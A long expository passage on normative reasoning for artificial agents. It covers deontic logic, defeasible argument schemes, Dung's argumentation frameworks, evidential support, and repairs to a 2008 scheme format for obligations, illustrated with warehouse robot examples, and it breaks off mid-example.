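# Obligations and permissions as defeasible argument schemes for artificial agents

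## Norms, agents and arguments that can be defeated

In the study of artificial agents, a norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted for an agent, and that the agent can break. An agent here is any program that chooses its own actions, such as a warehouse robot, a scheduling assistant or a program that negotiates contracts. One way to give an agent norms is to write them as argument schemes, which are reusable patterns of inference whose conclusions hold unless further information defeats them. This approach draws on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and on the theory of defeasible argument, which philosophers and computer scientists developed in the second half of the twentieth century.

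### Rules that an agent can break

Suppose a designer wants a warehouse robot to stay below two metres a second in the aisles. She can impose a hard constraint by putting a limiter in the motor controller. The robot then cannot go faster, whatever it computes, and the limit never enters its reasoning. Alternatively, she can store the speed limit as a rule that the robot consults when it chooses what to do. The motors would then allow a higher speed, but the rule gives the robot a reason not to use it.

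The limiter provides a guarantee, and for some hazards that matters more than anything the second design offers. But hard constraints can conflict when there are many of them, written by different people who did not foresee every circumstance. Suppose a second hard constraint keeps the robot at least three metres from any forklift, and a forklift comes up behind it at three metres a second in a narrow aisle. Soon no action satisfies both constraints, and a planner that searches only among actions satisfying every constraint returns nothing. Hard constraints also don't specify what to do after a breach. If a sensor fault lets the robot reach two and a half metres a second, it is in a state its design rules out, and it has no rule about slowing down or reporting the fault. A robot that represents the speed limit as a norm can record that the limit applies, that it has exceeded the limit, and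 that it now has a further obligation.

Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) make the same demand in *Deontic Logic*, a survey of problems in the field, but they start from autonomy. They argue that an autonomous agent must be able to take social norms into account in its decisions, whether it then follows or violates them. They add that such a system needs sanctions to make it more predictable. This is a disadvantage of the second design, since the limiter provided predictability without sanctions.

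### Obligation, permission and the standard logic

An obligation requires that some condition G hold, and a prohibition of G is an obligation that G not hold. A permission allows G, either through an explicit norm (a strong permission) or because there is no obligation to the contrary (a weak permission). A violation occurs when G is obligatory but does not hold. Calling this a violation does not imply that the agent was wrong, since it may have had an excellent reason. An exception is a case in which the norm does not bind, so acting against it is not a violation. For example, a father who speeds to get his child to hospital violates the speed limit, perhaps rightly, but an ambulance driver whom the law exempts does not.

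Standard deontic logic, the system that most later work builds on or departs from, takes obligation as its one basic notion. O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*". Then *p* is forbidden when O¬*p*, and permitted when ¬O¬*p*, which makes permission the dual of obligation just as possibility is the dual of necessity. An axiom, O*p* → ¬O¬*p*, excludes conflicting obligations. In the semantics, each possible world has a non-empty set of worlds that are acceptable from its standpoint, and O*p* is true when *p* holds in all of them. If *p* and ¬*p* were both obligatory, an acceptable world would have to contain a contradiction. The logic can consistently represent a violated obligation, because the actual world need not be among the acceptable ones. However, Broersen and colleagues recall that critics faulted it for failing to deal with duties that arise from a violation, such as a duty to make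 amends. It also cannot state a conflict of obligations without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the case of someone who has promised Jones to meet him now and promised Smith not to. The natural formalisation, O*j* together with O¬*j*, is inconsistent. Deleting the axiom does not help, because the remaining principles combine the two promises into O(*j* ∧ ¬*j*), and since a contradiction implies everything, they then yield O*q* for any *q*, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

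A defender can reply that the logic was never meant for such cases, and that O can stand only for what one ought to do all things considered. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished this from prima facie obligations, which other considerations can override. Someone who is due at lunch and whose child starts choking has two prima facie obligations, but all things considered ought only to help the child. This reply saves consistency, but the robot in the aisle still has to find out which obligation prevails, and the logic applies only once that is settled. It is also far from obvious that one of the two promises must prevail. Broersen and colleagues judge the early systems unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning because those systems exclude conflict, and they call it naive to treat permission as merely the dual of obligation.

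One family of deontic logics handles such conflicts by not allowing O*j* and O¬*j* to be combined into a single obligation, but this restriction also blocks harmless inferences. If the person with the two promises ought also to visit Tom, and ought to give Tom a letter if she visits him, these systems no longer allow the conclusion that she ought to give him the letter, although Tom has nothing to do with Jones or Smith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more recent systems suspend the troublesome principles only for obligations that actually conflict. These systems are already defeasible, because they allow an inference until a conflict turns up and then withdraw it.

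### Inferences that hold until something defeats them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Deduction is monotonic, so adding premises never removes a conclusion. Defeasible inference is nonmonotonic, so a new fact can require the reasoner to withdraw a conclusion while keeping every premise that led to it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew attention to this pattern in a 1949 talk. Even when a transaction meets the standard definition of a contract, a judge may find another circumstance that defeats the claim that a contract exists.

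Defeasible rules suit agents better than deductive rules with the exceptions written in, partly because nobody can list every exception. Even a complete list would be awkward, since an agent would have to verify that every exception was absent before it could conclude anything. With a defeasible rule, it draws the conclusion first and retracts it if it learns of an exception. The agent may still act before it learns of the exception, and no choice of logic removes that risk.

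Douglas Walton, a philosopher who worked on everyday argument, studied common patterns of this sort as argumentation schemes. According to *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, each scheme is a stereotypical pattern of reasoning with a matching set of critical questions, which serve as its conditions of defeat. Examples include argument from sign, from commitment and from expert opinion. In an argument from expert opinion, we might reason that Herbert is an ornithologist and says that not all swans are white, so not all swans are white. Natural critical questions are whether Herbert is competent, whether he said exactly that, and whether other ornithologists agree. Godden and Walton (2007) report the standard view that a successful argument of this type creates a presumption for its conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to the objector. The burden can shift back when the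 objector asks a critical question. According to *Visualization Tools, Argumentation Schemes and Expert Opinion Evidence*, the worth of an argument depends on how far this exchange has progressed.

An agent deliberating alone has no one to raise objections, so its designer must turn the critical questions into conditions that the program can check. Some become premises, which the agent must establish before it uses the scheme. Others become assumptions, which it may make until it has evidence against them. For example, an agent that treats Herbert's competence as a premise must see his credentials before it believes what he says, whereas an agent that assumes he is competent believes him until someone discredits him. A scheme written for a computer therefore lists its premises and assumptions separately. It also lists the conclusions it supports, the conclusions it attacks and the other schemes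 it undercuts.

The last of these terms comes from John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona. *Defeasible Reasoning* divides defeaters into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying the conclusion. If someone who has seen only white swans infers that all swans are white, testimony that some are not rebuts the inference. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from premises to conclusion. In Pollock's standard illustration, which appears in *Justification and Defeat*, someone infers that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that it is lit by a red light, which can make things look red when they are not. This is no reason to think the object is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light. The object still looks red and may be red, but its appearance no longer justifies the inference that it is.

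Rebuttal is mutual. The observed swans count against Herbert's claim just as his claim counts against the generalisation. Undercutting works in only one direction. If Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent, this undercuts the argument from Herbert's testimony, and nothing in that testimony counts against Simon. Simon's remark also indirectly reinstates the original inference about swans by defeating the argument against it.

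Arguments based on norms can be rebutted or undercut. A borrower who must return a library book by Friday has a reason to go to the library on Friday. If she has promised to spend that day with a sick friend, the promise is a rebuttal, because it gives her a reason not to go. A notice that the library has extended all loans by a month is an undercut, because it cancels the Friday deadline without giving her a reason to stay away.

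### Working out which arguments stand

When arguments attack one another, a reasoner needs a method for deciding which to accept. A simple rule is to accept an argument unless another accepted argument defeats it. This rule settles the swan example but fails when arguments defeat each other in a loop. In the swan example, nothing defeats Simon's remark, so Herbert's argument falls and the generalisation stands. To illustrate a loop, Pollock imagines a windowless room in which one reliable person reports that it is raining and another, just as reliable, reports that it is not. Each report defeats the other, so the rule cannot decide whether to accept either one without first deciding about the other.

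The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave a general treatment of defeasible arguments in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). The paper defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation recording which attacks which. The framework leaves out the content of the arguments, so rebuttals and undercuts are both represented as arrows between points.

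- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S attacks every argument that attacks it. In other words, S defends it.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- Let F(S) be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework one reaches it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing new appears.

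In Dung's example, spokesmen for two countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that talks are impossible because the other government does not recognise his (*i*₁). The second answers that the first government does not recognise his either (*a*). The first replies that the second government is a terrorist government (*i*₂). The arguments *i*₁ and *a* attack each other because each is a reason to blame the other side. *i*₂ attacks *a*, and nothing attacks *i*₂. In Pollock's terms *i*₂ is an undercut. It is offered as a justification for the first government's refusal to recognise the second, so it blocks the inference from that refusal to blame without disputing the refusal itself.

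We find the grounded extension by applying F repeatedly, starting with the empty set. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, so F(∅) = {*i*₂}. The set {*i*₂} defends *i*₁ because *i*₂ attacks *a*, the only attacker of *i*₁. It does not defend *a*, because no argument attacks *i*₂. So F({*i*₂}) = {*i*₁, *i*₂}. Applying F again gives the same set, so the grounded extension is {*i*₁, *i*₂}.

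The conflict-free sets are ∅, {*i*₁}, {*i*₂}, {*a*} and {*i*₁, *i*₂}. All are admissible except {*a*}, which has no defence against *i*₂. Since {*i*₁, *i*₂} contains every other admissible set, it is the only preferred extension. On this framework, a cautious reasoner, who accepts the grounded extension, and a credulous one, who adopts some preferred extension, therefore accept the same arguments.

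Without *i*₂, the grounded and preferred extensions differ. Two arguments remain, each attacking the other. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and presumably was one because he was a Quaker. Both arguments have an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But each argument also attacks its only attacker, so each is admissible on its own. The two together are not conflict-free, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument. A cautious reasoner therefore draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, while a credulous reasoner can accept either view but not both.

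The promises to Jones and Smith have the same structure. Standard deontic logic produced an inconsistency here, but the framework contains two coherent positions, one for each promise, and no explosion follows. If Jones calls off the meeting, his message attacks the argument for meeting him and nothing attacks the message, as in the quarrel of the two spokesmen. Both reasoners then conclude that the promise to Smith stands.

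An agent that cautiously accepts only the grounded extension can also miss conclusions that hold whichever option it chooses. Suppose a delivery agent has an argument for driving to the north depot today and another for driving to the south depot, and the two attack each other. Both also attack a third argument, that the van is free to go in for repair, and the third attacks a fourth, that the agent should keep the van. Both preferred extensions contain the fourth argument, so the agent should keep the van whichever depot it chooses. But the grounded extension is empty, because it is built up from unattacked arguments and every argument here has an attacker. Dung notes that the arguments shared by all preferred extensions can include more than the grounded extension does.

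Pollock recommends forming no belief from the two weather reports until more evidence comes in, which seems right. But someone who has promised Jones to meet him now, and promised Smith not to meet Jones, cannot wait in the same way, because staying at home keeps the promise to Smith and breaks the one to Jones. Broersen and colleagues listed as an open question whether tools made for nonmonotonic reasoning suit obligations and permissions, and this difference between suspending a belief and suspending an action is one reason for doubt. The preferred extensions set out the positions that an agent could defend, but choosing among them takes information that the attack relation does not contain.

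## How a scheme is written down and evaluated

Dung's framework takes a list of arguments and attacks as given, but an agent starts with facts and rules. It must build the arguments and find the attacks before it can compute an extension. A 2008 format designed for agents with norms covers this earlier stage. It provides a notation for schemes and two algorithms that build a graph of arguments from the agent's facts.

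### The five slots

The notation comes from the programming language Prolog. A predicate such as `testifies(ben, flew)` expresses one piece of information, here that Ben testifies that a certain bird flew. Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, so `testifies(W, P)` is a pattern that fits any witness and any claim. A scheme is a tuple of five sets:

⟨Defaults, Premises, Supports, Attacks, Undercuts⟩

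- *Defaults* contains assumptions, which the agent need not establish.
- *Premises* contains patterns that the agent must match with information it already has.
- *Supports* contains the conclusions that the scheme gives a reason to accept.
- *Attacks* contains the conclusions that it gives a reason to reject.
- *Undercuts* picks out uses of other schemes that this scheme blocks.

Any of the sets can be empty. No pattern may appear in more than one of the first four, and a variable in Supports or Attacks must also occur in Defaults or Premises. A simple scheme for testimony is ⟨{}, {`testifies(W, P)`}, {`P`}, {}, {}⟩. To apply it, the agent looks for variable values that make the premise identical to something it knows, a procedure called unification. Given `testifies(ben, flew)`, it sets W to `ben` and P to `flew`, and concludes `flew`. The scheme together with these values is an instantiated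 scheme. If Clara testifies as well, the agent has two instances of one scheme and can reject one while keeping the other.

Each entry in Undercuts pairs a target scheme with a mapping from the target's variables to patterns. The 2008 paper illustrates this with accrual, the strengthening of a conclusion by several independent reasons. Its accrual scheme has the premises `A`, `B`, `implies(A, C)` and `implies(B, C)`, and supports both `C` and `strongly(C)`. A companion scheme has the single premise `notAccrue(X, Y)` and undercuts the accrual scheme under a mapping that sends `A` to `X` and `B` to `Y` but leaves `C` open. Suppose two warehouse cameras each indicate that an aisle is blocked, but both photograph it through the same dirty window. The fact `notAccrue(camera1, camera2)` then stops the agent from combining their reports to strengthen any conclusion, but does not affect other combinations.

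This example also shows two weaknesses in the accrual scheme. The definition does not require A and B to be different, so one camera's report could accrue with itself. The undercut also removes only the extra strength, so the scheme cannot represent combined reasons that are weaker than each reason alone. Prakken, in *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, holds that this can happen because the reasons may not be independent. For example, two witnesses who give the same statement word for word may deserve less belief than either would alone.

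The language has no built-in negation. As far as the algorithms are concerned, `flew` and `not(flew)` are unrelated labels, and an agent could accept both. Most systems in this format therefore include two further schemes:

⟨{}, {`A`}, {}, {`not(A)`}, {}⟩

⟨{}, {`not(A)`}, {}, {`A`}, {}⟩

An agent that has `A` has a reason to reject `not(A)`, and vice versa. When it has both, the result is the same standoff as between the two arguments about Nixon. The standoff is symmetrical regardless of where the two predicates came from. For example, if a robot's speedometer shows that it is moving and a rule of thumb implies that it is standing still, the observation and the guess attack each other equally.

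### Two readings of Defaults

The 2008 paper explains the Defaults slot in two conflicting ways. Informally, a default is a premise that the agent may assume, and only the explicit presence of the default's negation prevents the agent from applying the scheme. Definition 3, which gives the conditions for an instantiated scheme, instead requires that no predicate listed under Defaults be in the agent's knowledge base.

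Suppose a designer adds `reliable(W)` to the Defaults of the testimony scheme. On the informal reading, the agent believes Ben until it learns `not(reliable(ben))`, which is surely what she intended. Under Definition 3, the agent may believe Ben only as long as it has no record of his being reliable. She could avoid this by listing `not(reliable(W))` instead. Either convention works if the definitions and the schemes both follow it, but those in the 2008 paper follow different ones. The paper's honouring scheme, which supports the inference that the agent will do what it is obliged to do, lists among its defaults that the obligation has not been violated. Under Definition 3, the agent would lose this inference on learning that there had been no violation.

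In a later paper, *Schemes of Inference, Conflict, and Preference in a Computational Model of Argument*, Bex and Reed (2011) give each scheme a set of presumptions, which a reasoner may assume hold, and a separate set of exceptions, which a reasoner may assume do not hold. Defaults is a list of presumptions on the informal reading, but a list of exceptions under Definition 3. This report uses the informal reading because the schemes for norms make sense only that way. From here on, a default is an assumption that the agent makes unless it has the negation, and the negation of `not(X)` is `X`.

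### Support that begins with evidence

Evaluating instantiated schemes requires tracking support as well as attacks, because if a conclusion's premises fall, the conclusion should fall too, even when nothing attacks it directly. The format therefore uses an evidential argument system, a triple (A, R*a*, R*e*), where A is a set of arguments, R*a* records which sets of arguments attack which argument, and R*e* records which sets support which argument. Links start from sets because premises often work only together.

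The special argument η represents support from the environment. It neither attacks other arguments nor is attacked by them. Oren and Norman, two of the three designers of the 2008 format, exclude attacks by η in *Semantics for Evidence-Based Argumentation* because such attacks would defeat their targets unconditionally, leaving no reason to include those targets. A support link from η can represent an observation by an infallible sensor or a default that stands until something attacks it.

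The definitions then follow Dung's, with support added:

- A set S supports an argument *a* if *a* is η itself, or if some non-empty subset of S has a support link to *a* and S without *a* supports every member of that subset.
- S carries out an *evidence-supported attack* on *a* if some subset of S has an attack link to *a* and S supports every member of that subset. The attack is minimal if no smaller part of S would suffice for it.
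- An argument *a* is acceptable with respect to S if S supports *a* and, for every minimal evidence-supported attack on *a*, S carries out an evidence-supported attack on some member of the attacking set.

Given this definition of acceptability, admissible sets and the preferred and grounded extensions are defined as in Dung's framework. An argument with no line of support back to η therefore cannot enter an extension, and other arguments need no defence against it.

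This wording corrects the original definition of support. Polberg and Oren (2014), in *Revisiting Support in Abstract Argumentation Systems*, found that the original failed when a conclusion needed two premises jointly. In their example, *a* and *b* each rest on η, and together they support *c*. The original definition required {η, *b*} to support *a*. Because it recognised direct support from the environment only when the set was exactly {η}, it then required {*b*} to support η, which nothing does, so *c* came out unsupported. Three of the 2008 paper's six schemes for norms have two premises, and an agent that followed the original wording could not use them even when both premises were plain facts. In the corrected version, every set supports η. Tang (2026), in *Evidential-Based Higher-Order Set Argumentation Framework*, still builds on the corrected definitions.

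Tang also questions whether a reasoner should always reject what it cannot trace to evidence. His example is relativity, which had determined supporters before experiments confirmed it. He offers a second semantics in which arguments that support only each other may be true, false or undecided. The strict rule of rejecting untraceable claims seems safer for an agent about to act. Two robots might each keep reporting a blocked aisle because the other does, even after the original sensor reading turns out to be faulty. The strict rule would reject both reports, while Tang's second semantics would allow the robots to go on confirming each other.

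### Two witnesses in the dark

The 2008 paper illustrates evidential support with an example about whether a bird flew. The example has four arguments besides η. Argument *b* is Ben's statement that the bird flew, and *c* is Clara's statement that it did not. (The names are added here; the paper has only letters.) Argument *a* is that it was dark, and that witnesses can be wrong in the dark. Argument *x* is that the bird flew, since birds normally fly and there is some evidence that this one did. Argument η supports all four, and *b* also supports *x*. Argument *a* attacks *b* and *c*, and *c* attacks *x*.

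To find the grounded extension, we start from {η} and add whatever is acceptable. At first only *a* is acceptable, because the other three all have attackers that η does not attack. Adding *a* makes *x* acceptable, because *a* attacks *c*, the only attacker of *x*. Nothing attacks *a*, so *b* and *c* stay out. The result is {η, *a*, *x*}, which is also the only preferred extension. The agent concludes that the bird flew, although it believes neither witness.

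Now suppose that Ben claims to have seen a man fly by waving his arms. People do not normally fly, so the link from η to *x* disappears and only *b* supports *x*. The darkness discredits both Clara's denial and Ben's statement, which leaves *x* without support, and the extension shrinks to {η, *a*}. In a framework with attacks alone, the two cases would be identical. Discrediting Clara would be enough to defend *x*, and the agent would believe that a man had flown.

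Oren and Norman report the objection that support is redundant, because an argument's presence in a framework already implies that something supports it. The flying man example is a good reply, because Ben's claim had support when someone added it to the framework and lost it during the evaluation. But support and attack are still unequal, as Oren and Norman acknowledge, because no amount of support can cancel a successful attack. In daylight, without *a*, Clara's statement alone defeats *x*, despite Ben's statement and the normal habits of birds, and it would still do so if twenty more witnesses agreed with Ben.

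### From facts to a graph

In the bird example, somebody drew the links by hand. The two algorithms derive them from schemes. To see how, let the agent's facts be `isBird`, `dark`, `testifies(ben, flew)` and `testifies(clara, not(flew))`, and give it the testimony scheme, the two negation schemes and these:

⟨{}, {`isBird`}, {`flew`}, {}, {}⟩

⟨{}, {`dark`}, {}, {}, {every use of the testimony scheme}⟩

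The first algorithm chains schemes. It starts with the facts and links each to η. Then it finds every way of matching the schemes' premises with predicates already present, and adds the resulting instances and their supported conclusions. It repeats this until a round adds nothing. In the example, the first round adds four instances. Two are instances of the testimony scheme, which yield `flew` and `not(flew)`. The other two are an instance of the scheme about birds, which yields `flew` again, and an instance of the scheme about darkness. The second round adds the negation schemes for `flew` and `not(flew)`. The negation schemes also match the other predicates, but there is nothing to attack there. The third round adds nothing, so the chaining stops.

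The algorithm derives both `flew` and `not(flew)`. At this stage the agent only collects possible arguments, and it checks their premises but ignores Defaults. This is sensible despite Definition 3, because a report that Ben is unreliable may itself be false, and the agent should not discard his testimony before weighing the report.

However, the chaining may never stop. For example, a designer who wants to prevent a reason from accruing with itself might add a scheme that infers `notAccrue(A, A)` from any `A`. The conclusion is itself a predicate, so the scheme applies to it in the next round, then to the new conclusion, and so on without end. The format doesn't prevent this, so the designer has to restrict her schemes to ones that cannot build ever longer predicates.

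The second algorithm turns the collection into an evidential argument system. Its nodes are η, all the predicates and all the scheme instances. It draws a support link from the set of each instance's premises to the instance, and another from the instance to each conclusion it supports. It also draws an attack link from the instance to each predicate it attacks, if that predicate is present, and to each instance it undercuts. When used by itself, the algorithm begins by linking η to every predicate, but the agent skips this step after the chaining because it would make every conclusion the agent had drawn count as evidence.

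The published algorithm lets all the predicates listed under Defaults attack the instance *jointly*. This has the reversed sense of Definition 3, and it also means that a scheme with two defaults survives when only one of them fails. A scheme with no defaults would be attacked by the empty set, against which there is no defence. On the reading adopted above, the negation of each default, if present, should attack the instance on its own, and an empty slot should produce no attack.

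With that repair, the agent accepts `flew`, as expected. The scheme about darkness undercuts both uses of testimony, so `not(flew)` has no support, while the scheme about birds still supports `flew`. If we remove `isBird`, the agent accepts neither `flew` nor `not(flew)`.

### Several preferred extensions

If we restore `isBird` and remove `dark`, nothing undercuts the witnesses, and `flew` and `not(flew)` attack each other through the negation schemes. There are now two preferred extensions, one with each predicate, and both contain the two pieces of testimony. (The hand-drawn graph gave Clara the victory in daylight, because it contained an attack from *c* on *x* and none in the other direction.)

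In the 2008 paper, such a result in reasoning about norms is a sign that the norms may conflict. By default, the agent reasons as though it will honour its obligations. If one obligation requires it to leave the door open and another requires it to shut the door, it infers both that the door will be open and that it will not be. Each preferred extension keeps one of these conclusions, as with the promises to Jones and Smith, and the agent has to decide which norm to give up.

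But counting extensions is an imperfect test for conflicting obligations. The case of Ben and Clara had two extensions but involved no norm, so an agent that finds several must trace the disagreement to its source before concluding that its obligations conflict. An agent can also miss a conflict. If a delivery agent ought to be at the north depot at noon and also ought to be at the south depot at noon, it will get a single extension containing both conclusions unless one of its facts or schemes rules out being in two places at once.

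### The Argument Interchange Format and ASPIC+

The 2008 format takes its basic structure from the Argument Interchange Format (AIF), a common language for exchanging data between argumentation programs. As Bex and Reed describe it, the AIF represents arguments as graphs, with information nodes for propositions and scheme nodes for the steps between them. A scheme node can represent an inference, a conflict or a preference, and two information nodes can be connected only through a scheme node. Predicates in the 2008 format correspond to information nodes, and instantiated schemes correspond to inference or conflict nodes. The designers call the translation trivial, which is nearly right, but a scheme that both supports one conclusion and attacks another has to become two nodes. Preference nodes have no direct counterpart in the 2008 format, where a preference between norms is an ordinary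 predicate that takes effect through an undercut.

The Argument Interchange Format (AIF) describes arguments without evaluating them. *A formal analysis of the AIF in terms of the ASPIC framework* (Bex, Prakken and Reed, 2010) records the criticism that the AIF took no account of formal argumentation systems and their semantics. The 2008 format filled that gap with evidential argument systems. *On logical reifications of the argument interchange format*, by Bex, Modgil and colleagues, later filled it by mapping the AIF onto ASPIC+, a general framework for systems of structured argument.

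An argument in ASPIC+ is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules, some strict and some defeasible. Other arguments can attack it at a premise that is not an axiom, at a conclusion drawn by a defeasible rule, or at the application of such a rule. The last of these is called an undercut. ASPIC+ gives each defeasible rule a name, so one can undercut a rule *r* by arguing that *r* does not apply. In the 2008 format, the undercutting scheme has to contain a full copy of its target, so a designer who adds an assumption to one scheme must find and correct every undercut directed at it. In ASPIC+, undercuts always succeed, but an attack on a premise or a conclusion fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target, which would let a robot prefer its speedometer to its rule of thumb.

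In the other direction, Prakken, in *On support relations in abstract argumentation as abstractions of inferential relations*, showed how to translate ASPIC+ into evidential argument systems. The set of an argument's sub-arguments supports it, and η supports any argument that has none. The preferred extensions stay the same, provided that no argument attacks another that it also supports. So evidential systems are expressive enough to encode a much richer language of rules. Prakken doubts that they need links from sets of arguments, since he obtains a similar result with support links between single arguments and sees no need for attacks by sets. The 2008 algorithm is some evidence for his view of attacks, because once each default is treated separately, every attack link it draws starts from a single node. Its support links still need sets, because a scheme with two premises requires both.

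## Honouring obligations by default and recording violations

The 2008 paper writes an obligation as `obliged(G)`, where G is the condition that ought to hold. Two of its schemes connect obligations with what actually happens. The violation scheme is

⟨{}, {`obliged(G)`, `not(G)`}, {`violated(obliged(G))`}, {}, {}⟩

and the honouring scheme is

⟨{`not(ignored(obliged(G)))`, `not(violated(obliged(G)))`}, {`obliged(G)`}, {`G`}, {}, {}⟩

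The honouring scheme has the obligation as its only premise and G as its conclusion, assuming that the agent has neither chosen to ignore the obligation nor violated it. The violation scheme has the additional premise that G does not hold.

### From "ought" to "is"

The violation scheme only records that an obligation has been broken, which is hard to object to. The honouring scheme is stranger, because it concludes that G is true from the premise that G ought to be true. The designers included it because an agent has to work out what the world would be like if it complied. Otherwise it could not discover that keeping one obligation breaks another, or that compliance has a side effect it would rather avoid. So the scheme adds G, and the agent draws further conclusions from it.

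However, G enters the knowledge base as an ordinary predicate, in the same form as an observation. It could be a prediction that the agent will comply, or it could be part of a plan. The scheme does not mark G as a plan, so other schemes will use it as a statement of fact, even when it is currently false. For example, if the agent plans to shut an open door, other schemes will treat the door as already shut.

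In deontic logic, *DefDiode* (Tan and van der Torre, 1995) had already separated the ideal from the normal, using a semantics with one ordering of situations by how ideal they are and another by how normal they are. Obligations belong to the first ordering and default assumptions to the second. The honouring scheme treats what is ideal as also normal, which is reasonable for an agent that nearly always complies but less so for one that often fails to.

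The effects show up as soon as a designer extends the system. Parent and van der Torre list both violation detection and compliance detection among the inference patterns in the literature on deontic logic. The 2008 paper has no scheme for compliance, and the obvious one would be

⟨{}, {`obliged(G)`, `G`}, {`complied(obliged(G))`}, {}, {}⟩

But the honouring scheme would supply its second premise. Given only `obliged(G)`, the agent would infer G and then that it had complied. It would do this for every obligation it did not know it had breached.

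### One obligation and an open door

Suppose a robot must keep the door of a cold store shut, and its camera shows the door open. Its facts are `obliged(shut)` and `not(shut)`, and η, the argument that represents evidence from the environment, has a support link to each. The honouring scheme yields `shut`, and the violation scheme yields `violated(obliged(shut))`. `shut` and `not(shut)` attack each other through the two negation schemes. The recorded violation also attacks the use of the honouring scheme because it contradicts one of that scheme's assumptions.

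In one preferred extension, which contains `obliged(shut)`, `not(shut)` and `violated(obliged(shut))`, the robot accepts the observation and records the violation, as one would expect. In another, which contains `obliged(shut)` and `shut`, it concludes that it has complied and rejects what its camera shows.

This second position is admissible because it defends itself against both attacks on it. The observation `not(shut)` attacks `shut`, and the recorded violation attacks the step that led to `shut`. Since the violation has the observation as a premise, the position counters both by attacking `not(shut)`. The link from η supports the observation but does not protect it from attack.

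Cautiously accepting only the grounded extension does not help either. The only predicate it contains is `obliged(shut)`, because every other predicate either has an attacker or depends on one that does. A robot that accepted only this extension could not conclude whether the door was open and would record no violation. The problem would also arise on the published reading of Defaults, which differs from this report's. On that reading the violation would not attack the honouring step, but `shut` and `not(shut)` would still attack each other, and both positions would survive.

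When there are several preferred extensions, the 2008 paper has the agent pick an obligation O, add `not(honoured(O))` to its knowledge base, and repeat the calculation until one extension remains. As written, this has no effect, because no scheme contains `honoured`. If the agent adds `ignored(obliged(shut))` instead, the honouring step fails and only the extension with the violation remains. This is the right result, but to reach it the agent has to declare that it is ignoring the obligation, when it may have been trying to comply and someone else propped the door open.

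### Beliefs before obligations

*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) defines a wishful thinker as someone who systematically believes what she strongly desires when she has no reason to believe the contrary. If we replace desires with obligations, an agent using the honouring scheme fits this definition even when the scheme works as intended. The robot at the cold store goes further because it can reject a reason it has to believe the contrary.

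The usual remedy comes from work on desires. Thomason's *Desires and Defaults* (2010, a revision of a paper first published in 2000) represents both beliefs and desires as default rules. In one example, a hiker thinks that it will rain and that the rain will make him wet, but he would rather stay dry. If beliefs and desires had equal standing, he could conclude that it will rain and that he will stay dry. Thomason therefore blocks a desire whenever the applicable beliefs contradict it, so the hiker has to conclude that he will get wet.

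This holds even when the beliefs are uncertain. Suppose someone who is out believes that his umbrella is at home, and would like to have it with him in an hour. As Thomason points out, without the restriction he could plan simply to wait for the hour to pass. Similarly, an agent that uses the honouring scheme may infer that the door will be shut and so see no need to shut it.

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) applies Thomason's argument to obligations. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, each of which the architecture represents as a set of rules. The agent starts with a set of observations, which no rule can override. At each step, it applies the highest-priority rule whose conditions are already in the set and whose conclusion does not contradict it, and adds that conclusion to the set. In six of the 24 possible rankings of the four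 components, beliefs come first, so no obligation can overrule a belief. Agents with these rankings are called realistic. Realistic agents are "social" if they rank obligations above desires and "selfish" if they do the reverse.

In the cold store example, the observation `not(shut)` is in the set from the start. The obligation would add `shut`, which contradicts it, so the rule never applies and there is only one outcome. That outcome gives the correct state of the door, but it contains no sign that the robot was under an obligation or breached one, because an obligation in BOID is a rule and not a statement in the set. Broersen and colleagues remark that a clash between a belief and an obligation means that a violation has occurred, but their calculation does not record it. The violation scheme does, which is a good reason to repair the 2008 schemes instead of replacing them with BOID.

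*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes BOID's priority function as predefined and static. This is a limitation when obligations compete with desires, because the better choice may depend on what is at stake. A fixed priority seems right for beliefs, because the importance of a door being shut is not evidence that it is shut.

### Protecting the facts

The smallest repair to the 2008 format is to draw no attack links to facts, meaning predicates that were in the knowledge base before any scheme was applied. In the example, nothing then attacks `not(shut)`, so the violation follows from it and the honouring step fails. The only preferred extension, which is also the grounded extension, contains the obligation, the observation and the violation.

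Protecting facts from attack works only if the facts are reliable. According to the 2008 paper, the knowledge base may also hold contested facts. If one camera shows the door open, another shows it shut, and both reports are immune from attack, the agent accepts both `shut` and `not(shut)`. A designer can avoid this by storing only the readings as facts, for example `reads(camera1, not(shut))`, and using a defeasible scheme to infer the state of the door. A report that the camera is broken can then undercut the inference. But `not(shut)` is now a derived conclusion, so arguments from the honouring scheme can attack it again.

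Adding an undercut that blocks the honouring scheme whenever there is a reason to believe `not(G)` fails for the same reason that the recorded violation failed to settle the matter. The undercut would have `not(shut)` as a premise, and `shut` attacks that premise.

The designer needs BOID's ordering. The agent first evaluates the schemes about how the world is and fixes the conclusions that survive. It then applies the honouring scheme, whose conclusions cannot attack anything already fixed. If the two cameras disagree, the agent has two internally consistent sets of beliefs to consider, and the obligation gives it no reason to prefer the camera that shows the door shut.

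Even this ordering leaves a gap, which Thomason found in his own system. Someone would like decaffeinated coffee, and knows that he can have it only if it is available. He has no other information. No belief contradicts the desire, so the system concludes that he has decaf, and then that decaf is available. The honouring scheme allows the same mistake. Suppose a robot ought to be charged by the end of its shift, and has this scheme, which records that charging requires a free dock:

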